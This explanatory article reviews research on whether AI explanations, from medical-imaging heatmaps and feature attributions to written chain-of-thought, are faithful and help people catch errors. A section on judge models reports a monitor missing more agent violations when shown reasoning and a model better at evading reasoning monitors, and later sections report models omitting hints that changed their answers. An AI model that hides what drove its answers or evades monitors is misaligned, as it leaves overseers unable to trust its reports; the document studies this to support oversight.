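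Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table combines figures from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and from Afroogh and colleagues.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
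|---|---|
| Sound model, no heatmap | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for the biased models were largely faithful explanations of bad predictions. The model that relied on age had picked up signs of it such as low bone density, and its heatmap marked areas outside the lungs. Clinicians should have taken this as a warning, but the heatmap did little to help them recover from the model's errors. They could ignore a built-in explanation in the same way. Hiding the heatmaps wouldn't have helped either, since the biased models did at least as much harm without them. Testing the model separately on older and younger patients, as supporters of outcome testing recommend, would probably have exposed the bias before any clinician used it.

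Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, rated the answer and the explanation separately. In their study, 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists each looked at 80 X-rays. Each X-ray came with a finding suggested by an AI system, such as "pneumonia", and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. They saw only the suggestion for 20 of the X-rays, a heatmap as well for another 20, a written explanation as well for 20, and both for the last 20. The researchers arranged for 70% of the suggestions to be right. Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggestion was correct and rated the factual correctness of its explanation from 1 to 7.

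The explanations could affect the participants in four ways.

| | Explanation in the lower-rated half | Explanation in the higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion wrong | Exposes the mistake | Makes the mistake convincing |
| Suggestion right | Casts doubt on a right answer | Supports a right answer |

Averaged over all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, but Kayser and colleagues found differences when they separated the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who read only a written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who also saw a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. When the written explanation for a wrong suggestion was one of the better ones, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no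 explanation. An explanation full of true observations about an X-ray can therefore do harm by making a wrong diagnosis more believable.

The participants liked the written explanations best. They also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. A hospital that chose explanations based on its doctors' preferences would have picked the kind that did worst when the AI was wrong.

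But when good explanations came with right answers and poor ones with wrong answers, seeing both text and a heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over seeing no explanation. Text alone gave no such benefit. Because Kayser and colleagues chose the X-rays to include plenty of explanations of every quality, these averages don't predict what would happen in an ordinary clinic, where poor explanations might accompany wrong answers more or less often.

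The radiologists' ratings also don't measure faithfulness. If a text correctly described fluid in a lung, they would rate it as correct even if the fluid had no effect on the model's decision.

### Right answers rejected and false headlines believed

A bad explanation can also discourage people from following good advice. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, along with answers and explanations from a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of those came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the right answer was to discard "flowers" from a list of words because the others named particular flowers, but the explanation said the others were colours.

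The students did significantly worse on puzzles when a right answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one. If you picked one student's accuracy at random from each set of puzzles, the accuracy with good explanations would be higher about 79% of the time. The effect was largest for the weakest students. Yet the students' confidence in their final answers hardly differed, and Cabitza and colleagues took this to mean that the students hadn't noticed anything wrong with the explanations.

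That conclusion is less certain than the drop in accuracy, because a student who spotted a silly explanation, rejected the advice and trusted their own reasoning would also have felt confident. The experiment was small, and the puzzles with misleading explanations may have been harder. Still, the experiment shows that people don't always check an answer even when checking is easy, since anyone who knew the flowers could have confirmed the answer without the explanation.

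*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) examines the opposite problem, false claims made more believable. The researchers asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation. To produce false explanations, the researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for headlines that were false. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants because it includes people who rated trivia instead of headlines.

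A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72. The label had the larger effect in both cases, but the explanation added considerably to it. People who did well on a test of whether they stop to question their first answer were not significantly better protected.

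Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that novelty and emotion may be responsible, as with fake news. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations often agree with what readers already believe, which leaves less room for their ratings to move. The researchers had also filtered the explanations for quality, because they wanted to test deception at its most effective.

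More encouragingly, false explanations were less convincing when they were logically invalid, meaning that their claims wouldn't support the label even if true. Readers can check this without knowing any facts about the news. Faithfulness is hardly at issue in this experiment, because the researchers chose the label first and GPT-3 wrote a justification to fit it.

### When explanations help people catch errors

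Some experiments with favourable results included no errors for participants to catch. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so anything that persuaded the clinicians to agree would have raised their scores.

The benefits are usually small when the advice can be wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review of the research, found a low risk of bias in only eight studies, 15.7% of the total. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Seeing an AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase wasn't statistically significant.

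One possible explanation is that readers catch errors only when they can easily check the answer. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) cites Fok and Weld's argument that feature attributions typically don't let people verify an AI system's recommendation. A heatmap over a lung shows a doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to make the diagnosis. By contrast, if a system answers a question about a document and highlights the sentence containing the answer, the reader can check it in seconds.

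Pafla and colleagues tried a task like that with 136 people, who judged an AI system's answers to questions about a passage. Half the answers were wrong. Even here, the explanations didn't reliably help. Two groups that saw no explanations did better than those that saw explanations from ChatGPT, heatmaps drawn by people, or one kind of machine-made heatmap. Participants rated heatmaps made with integrated gradients as the least helpful and least trustworthy, yet the people who saw them scored highest. These unconvincing heatmaps may have encouraged distrust, which was useful with a system that was wrong so often.

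Making answers easy to check therefore seems to help only if people check them, and a fluent explanation can discourage them from doing so. Danry and colleagues describe earlier experiments that pushed people to check. In one, people choosing healthy food had limited access to the AI's recommendations, so they had to think for themselves first. They relied on the system less but found the task more demanding. In another, the AI asked questions instead of giving reasons, and people recognised logically flawed statements better than when an always-correct system explained the answers. Afroogh and colleagues want similar safeguards, such as asking doctors why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it.

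### Machine readers

Companies increasingly use judge models, which are language models prompted to assess another model's work, to monitor AI agents that write code or operate software. The judge may receive only a record of the agent's actions, or it may also receive the agent's written reasoning. The reasoning often helps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

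The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a case where a judge did worse, not better, when it saw a model's reasoning. According to Exame, the institute ran a simulated security exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, judged records of violations by the older GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. This resembles what happened to the clinicians who read a plausible text about a wrong diagnosis. But OpenAI doesn't say in its documentation how many records the test covered or why the judge did worse, so the result doesn't establish that the judge missed more violations because the reasoning persuaded it. The miss rates also don't show whether the judge raised fewer false alarms when it saw the reasoning.

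The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, and the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A judge from another company might have done better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the same models, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, although monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

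Developers can run the judge twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning added, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. In the institute's exercise, this would have missed no more than about 19% of the violations, but it would probably have raised more false alarms.

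## Whether tests can tell a right feature attribution from a wrong one

The tests that Guided Backprop, integrated gradients and other attribution methods did badly on need checking too. Researchers have no known correct answers to compare these tests' results with either, but they can at least check whether a test gives consistent results. Psychologists do the same with questionnaires, because a questionnaire must give consistent results to measure what it is supposed to, although consistency alone doesn't show that it does.

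### Measures that change the winner

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested two measures of fidelity, or how well a heatmap matches what the model does. One replaces pixels in order of their scores and records how fast the model's confidence falls. The other replaces single pixels and computes the correlation between each pixel's score and the change in confidence. The paper applied both to four heatmap methods and an edge detector, using 10,000 small photographs.

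The method that came first depended on what replaced the highest-scoring pixels. It was the gradient multiplied by the input when the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP when it was random colours. Replacing the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should do little damage if the heatmap is good, reversed the ranking. The edge detector was then among the best, although it ignores the model. Edge detectors give low scores to large patches of one colour, and changing part of such a patch to the average colour removes little information.

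The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means random rankings, the highest result was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The two measures also hardly agreed. Their correlation across images ranged from 0 for SHAP to 0.34 for a heatmap of gradient sizes. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and one collection of photographs, and they conclude only that such measures can be unreliable.

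Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same sensitivity when they compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50. They also proved that it affects linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. Suppose a model's score is twice the brightness of pixel A plus the brightness of pixel B, with A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. Turning A black lowers the score by 0.2 and turning B black lowers it by 0.9, so B seems more important. But adding the same small amount of noise to either pixel changes the score twice as much for A, so A seems more important, and both results are true of the model. For linear models, replacing pixels with zeros makes integrated gradients one of the best possible methods, while adding noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

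Ideally, the replacement would remove the information in the pixels without making the image unlike the training data, but none of the replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. Starting with only replacement pixels and restoring the important original ones gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the score then came from images unlike the training data. They got a better compromise by generating a replacement image for each network, designed to produce activations of zero in its second-to-last layer. A related problem with text, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), is that deletion tests can remove more information for one attribution method than for another, which makes the comparison unfair unless researchers correct for it.

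Better replacements won't remove every conflict, because researchers also define faithfulness in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the output falls when the features cited in the explanation are removed. Another, sufficiency, is how far it falls when only those features remain. A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency.

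Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 1 to anyone with both a guarantor and a deposit, 0.5 to anyone else with a steady job, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant has all three and scores 1. Here are two possible explanations for that score.

| Explanation | Score without this feature | Score with only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| "steady job" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "guarantor" | 0.5 | 0 |

"Guarantor" scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing the guarantor halves the score while removing the job leaves it unchanged. "Steady job" scores better on sufficiency, because a job alone gives half the score while a guarantor alone gives none. If a developer reports only one of these measures, that choice partly determines which attribution looks better.

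*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a measure that turns the explanations into a small predictor and tests how well it matches the model on new data. Within a given dataset and model, the measure's rankings had a correlation of only 0.45 with those of an established faithfulness measure. Some measures are also much easier for certain methods to do well on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one measure checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, so any method designed to have that property passes automatically.

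### Why passing the scrambling test proves little

Guided Backprop failed the scrambling test on ordinary photographs and digits because its heatmaps hardly changed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may partly explain this result. If an image contains only a digit on a blank background, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. The correct heatmap for the trained network also marks the digit, so a sound method could produce similar heatmaps for both networks.

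They therefore designed tasks where the correct heatmaps should differ between trained and untrained networks. In one, a network looked at pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. Guided Backprop marked the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one. In another task, the network had to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and again the heatmap changed with training. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed the test on these tasks.

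Guided Backprop is still not useful for ordinary photographs, because a user couldn't tell from the heatmap whether the network had learnt anything. But this does show that whether a method fails also depends on the model and the task. Padmanabhan and colleagues found a clear example in programs that locate objects in pictures. One of the programs they tested has no ReLUs, a common network component. Guided Backprop differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, so the two methods are the same on that program.

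Passing is even weaker evidence than failing. Suppose a method always swapped the weights in the lender's formula, giving 3 to income and 1 to the postcode. Its scores would change whenever the formula changed, so it would pass, but it would be wrong about both factors. Sensitivity to the model is at most necessary for a correct attribution, and only when the correct attributions for the two models differ. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that this condition is too weak to separate the existing methods, although their evidence is mostly example heatmaps that they judged by eye.

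### When methods disagree

People who use attributions at work often find that two methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

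The researchers then compared six methods on tables of records, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they took the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. On the COMPAS data, the disagreement over a neural network was similar to or greater than the disagreement over a simple weighted formula.

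Two methods can disagree and both be correct. The lender's postcode has a gradient of 3, which is its weight in the formula, but integrated gradients can give it 0 if the applicant and the baseline have the same postcode value. A user with a particular question may still get the wrong answer from one of them.

Agreement doesn't prove that two methods are right either, because they can share a mistake. Chaszczewicz describes how researchers rejected one kind of explanation for text models partly because it didn't match gradients. Others replied that this assumed the gradients were nearly ideal. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but they would still need separate evidence that the shared explanation was right.

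Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations of a COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose a common version of SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it appeared, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. They said they preferred a method because of its theory or its newer publication date, because the explanation matched their intuition, or because they thought it suited tabular data. By the researchers' count, 12 of the 14 participants (86%) who had encountered conflicting explanations at work relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or gave no way to resolve the conflict. The other two used some measure of fidelity, which may have had the problems that Tomsett and colleagues found.

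### Two models with the same score

One participant trusted integrated gradients because it is rigorous and satisfies certain axioms. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that two of those axioms can make the scores useless for predicting what will happen if a feature changes, which people often want to know.

The models $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$ each have a single input. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1.

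| Input | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

Both outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any method whose scores add up to the change in output must give $x$ a score of 1 in both models. Integrated gradients, for example, give $x$ a score of $\int_0^1 (4 - 6\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1$ in $g$. But a further small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$, because $g$ peaks at $x = 2/3$ and is falling at $x = 1$. If $x$ were an applicant's income and each model belonged to a different lender, advice to earn slightly more, based on this score, would help the applicant with the lender using $f$ but hurt them with the lender using $g$.

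The score of 1 correctly describes how the output differs from the baseline, but it would be a mistake to infer that more of the feature would raise the output further. The plain gradient at $x = 1$ does distinguish the two functions, since it is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$.

The theorem extends this to models with many features, for attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

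There are also two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. For example, the user may ask about a small rise in income when the baseline is every past applicant. The second is that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line segments elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

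Under these assumptions, you can pick any behaviour near the input and any score, and some possible model will have both. The proof fixes the model near the input and bends it elsewhere until the score comes out as required. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still have the same score. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the score whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. Let $p$ be the lowest chance that the rule is right about any model where the output rises, and $q$ the lowest chance for any model where it falls. Then

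$$p + q \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0, so no rule that uses only the score can guarantee better results than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions could be more reliable on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tables of records and three image collections. They checked whether each method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, within a tenth of the feature's range, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. However, the image results concern changes to single pixels, which most people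 don't use heatmaps to find out about.

The theorem doesn't apply in several cases. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives its weight. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The theorem also doesn't apply to the lender's rule, because each feature has only two values and so has no range of nearby values to test. Nor does it cover methods that don't have both properties, though these aren't necessarily reliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring features in groups can avoid it.

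### Shortcuts nobody suspected

An attribution would be especially valuable if it revealed a fault that nobody had thought to look for. In the X-ray experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps could mark a planted hospital tag when it was in the image, but this was weak evidence that the network relied on the tag. On similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, the heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for a network that relied on it and 0.46 to 0.61 for one that ignored it. Guided Backprop scored highest in both cases, so it was the best at showing a real shortcut but also gave the strongest false alarm.

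When the tag was absent, three of the four methods gave different heatmaps for the two networks, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. But these heatmaps couldn't mark the missing tag, and a user with only one of the networks would have had no second set of heatmaps to compare them with.

The 200 participants in the same study rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

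| What people saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, even when nobody had warned them about shortcuts. But a rating of 3 means only that they were undecided.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information may be in the heatmaps even if people can't see it. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then trained a classifier to predict from a network's explanations which group it belonged to. On networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time when it used integrated gradients heatmaps for pictures of three-dimensional shapes. It did almost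 as well on images that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to a class unconnected with it, where a person would see nothing wrong. On simpler two-dimensional shapes, its overall accuracy was between 72% and 83%.

These results show that heatmaps can contain traces of a hidden shortcut. They don't provide a way to detect unsuspected shortcuts, though, because the classifier learnt from dozens of networks with the same shortcut, and someone had to know about that shortcut to train those networks.

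### Fixing the question first

Without using heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues tested which of their own networks relied on the tag. They added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the tag. They classified a network as relying on a shortcut if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

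Defenders of post-hoc explanation can accept that no single score settles whether an attribution is "right". They can instead decide what they want to know, such as whether a higher income would reverse a refusal, and test that directly with an intervention. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach, and their theorem doesn't apply to it because the user observes the model's behaviour instead of inferring it from a score.

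The number of model runs a test needs depends on the question. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, a user wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect the sensitivity over 90% of the time without any false alarms. That is easy for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. The changed inputs can also be unlike the data the model was trained on.

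Someone also has to suggest what to change in a direct test. Attributions can help, and a false suggestion only wastes a test. A shortcut that no heatmap shows is more dangerous, because nobody will test for it.

### Building models with known answers

Another way to check attributions is to compare them with a known correct answer. Researchers often generate data by a known rule, train a model on it, and assume the model has learnt the rule. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, point out that a trained model may be imperfect or may have found a different rule that fits the data. They therefore set the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network does one known thing.

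One network has features that cancel each other out. In a hospital, for example, a normal temperature usually suggests a lower risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. In another network, a value of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would. A method that multiplies the gradient by the input gives that feature a score of zero, however much it affects the output. Tests like these also help distinguish a bad method from a badly programmed one, and Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements attribution.

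Researchers can know exactly how a network works and still have no agreed way to divide the credit for its output among the inputs. Lee and colleagues provide correct attribution scores for networks that compute "A and B" or "A or B", but for arbitrary logical formulas they use a general measure of fidelity instead. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses interventions to construct the correct scores for simple images, time series and tables, then measures how far each method's scores differ from them. The result still depends on which interventions the researchers choose, as it did with black and noisy pixels.

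Researchers can also use interventions to check attributions inside a large model, without a planted answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 patterns of activations with the effects of changing each pattern directly. The scores were moderately informative about which patterns mattered most, with rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the experiment. They did not predict whether strengthening a pattern would push the output up or down. In the version that used a linear classifier, the correlation for direction was −0.05, compared with 0.41 for the classifier's own weights.

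SHAP's definition may explain part of that gap. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by its value minus its average value. A feature with a positive weight therefore gets a negative score whenever its value is below average, even though increasing that value would raise the output.

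## Whether false written reasoning can be detected

Written reasoning is easier to read than a heatmap, but it can also be unfaithful. To detect this, researchers can plant an influence on the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or they can try to judge whether reasoning that a model wrote without interference is faithful. The second task is much harder, but it is the one that users face.

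### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that written reasoning can mislead. In an early experiment (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models often picked that position for new questions even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for their answers.

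Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Models also write misleading reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) documented models that made a mistake in one step and corrected it in a later one without saying so. For example, a model might calculate that the long side of a triangle is 16, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The 13 is correct but doesn't follow from the written steps. A careful reader can catch this because the text contradicts itself, but can't catch an omitted hint the same way because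 the omission creates no contradiction.

The rates are higher for some newer models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each of 498 questions came with hints towards a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

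DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost double its earlier 39%. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first test, and the judge may have used a looser standard. The judge's standard can matter a great deal. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran a second method on the same 10,276 cases. This method searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested", counts any match as an acknowledgment, and passes the remaining cases to three other judge models.

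| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

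The two methods differed most on hints that cited a professor's opinion. Only the second method counted 883 of these cases as acknowledgments, and only Claude Sonnet 4 counted another 2. The methods agreed on 56.5% of the cases with this hint, when chance alone would have produced about 54%. Much of the disagreement comes from responses that mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. For example, a model can write "the professor thinks it's C, but let me check", then produce an independent-looking argument for C. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the second method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

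People learn even less when an application hides the reasoning and shows only the final answer, because most acknowledgments of the hint appear only in the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models referred to the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### How much research depends on it

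Barez and colleagues also examined how often researchers treat written reasoning as an account of what the model did. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chains of thought. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the papers by what would happen to their claims if the reasoning didn't reflect the model's computation. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument would fail. The share was higher among papers on medicine (14 of 35) and on autonomous vehicles and robots (14 of 37).

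The overall figure may be too high. Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand, without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed with it about ten that it had counted as depending on faithful reasoning. If the sample resembled the whole collection, GPT-4o would have counted about 22 of the 100, so it may have been wrong about almost half of those. Most of the ten used written reasoning as part of a method, for example as a training signal, without claiming that it explained the model. GPT-4o may also have missed papers that it should have counted, which would make the true figure higher.

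### Whether an omission makes the reasoning false

The best reply to the hint experiments is that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a network does many things at once, so any account in a few sentences has to leave most of them out. The paper supports this with three experiments, mostly on small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It uses three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares that mark the correct option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the new question. By the usual test, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful.

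The first experiment applied the filler and unlearning tests to the reasoning that had failed. Replacing the whole text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model with the black squares. For the same model, at least half of the reasoning texts that the researchers could test by unlearning contained a step that changed the answer when it was removed from the network.

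The second experiment gave the models more chances to mention the hint. The researchers ran each question 128 times and kept the $n$ runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer. If $c$ of those runs mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen runs does so is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$ for one model, Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. It hardly rose when the hint was the metadata or the black squares. The researchers conclude that the models could report the professor's influence but often ran out of room to do so, while they may have been genuinely unfaithful about the other hints.

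This is weaker evidence than it seems. For any model, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ runs can't fall as $k$ grows. If a model mentioned the professor in a random tenth of its runs, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be about $1 - 0.9^{16} = 0.81$. If it mentioned the metadata once in 500 runs, the chance would be only 0.03. Different rates of mention per run could therefore produce both the steep curve and the flat ones. In any case, someone who asks a question once sees the reasoning from only one run, so a mention of the hint in a different run wouldn't help them.

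The third experiment is stronger. It measures how much of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given a prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c),$$

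averaged over the questions. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.2. Adding the professor's opinion but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.1. Removing the opinion but inserting the new reasoning raises it to 0.6, an indirect effect of 0.4. In this invented case, most of the influence passes through the text.

The professor's opinion had an indirect effect clearly above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, which explicitly contains the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. In one larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the metadata had a negative indirect effect, so the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

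These results show that the reasoning isn't mere decoration, but they don't show that it's a good explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from an incorrect hint, the steps it wrote may well have helped to produce the answer, but they would still have misled a reader about where the answer came from. Barez and colleagues don't expect reasoning to describe every computation either, but they do expect it to include every factor that causally affected the answer, and a hint that reversed the answer surely did. The paper's own judge model was also poor at spotting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. However, the first experiment's results held up when the researchers kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

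### Labelling individual cases

A hint experiment can show that a model often omits things from its reasoning, but a doctor can't use one to check whether the reasoning in front of them is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of labelled examples for testing methods that try to check individual pieces of reasoning. Four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge. Two experts on language models labelled more than 1,000 pieces of the models' reasoning, first separately and then in discussion, and marked over 300 as unfaithful. They discarded the cases they couldn't agree on.

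The experts looked for two kinds of fault. In post-hoc reasoning, the model seems to have settled on an answer before writing steps to justify it. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but don't connect the question to the answer. The most common specific signs were skipped steps and a one-sided choice of reasons.

Shen and colleagues tried eleven detectors on these examples. Two were simple baselines, random guessing and a measure of how fluent the text is. Five ran the model again after inserting mistakes, shuffling the answer options, removing steps, cutting the reasoning short or paraphrasing it. Two used the probabilities that the model assigned to words and answers. The last two were judge models, one that checked each step and one that assessed the reasoning as a whole.

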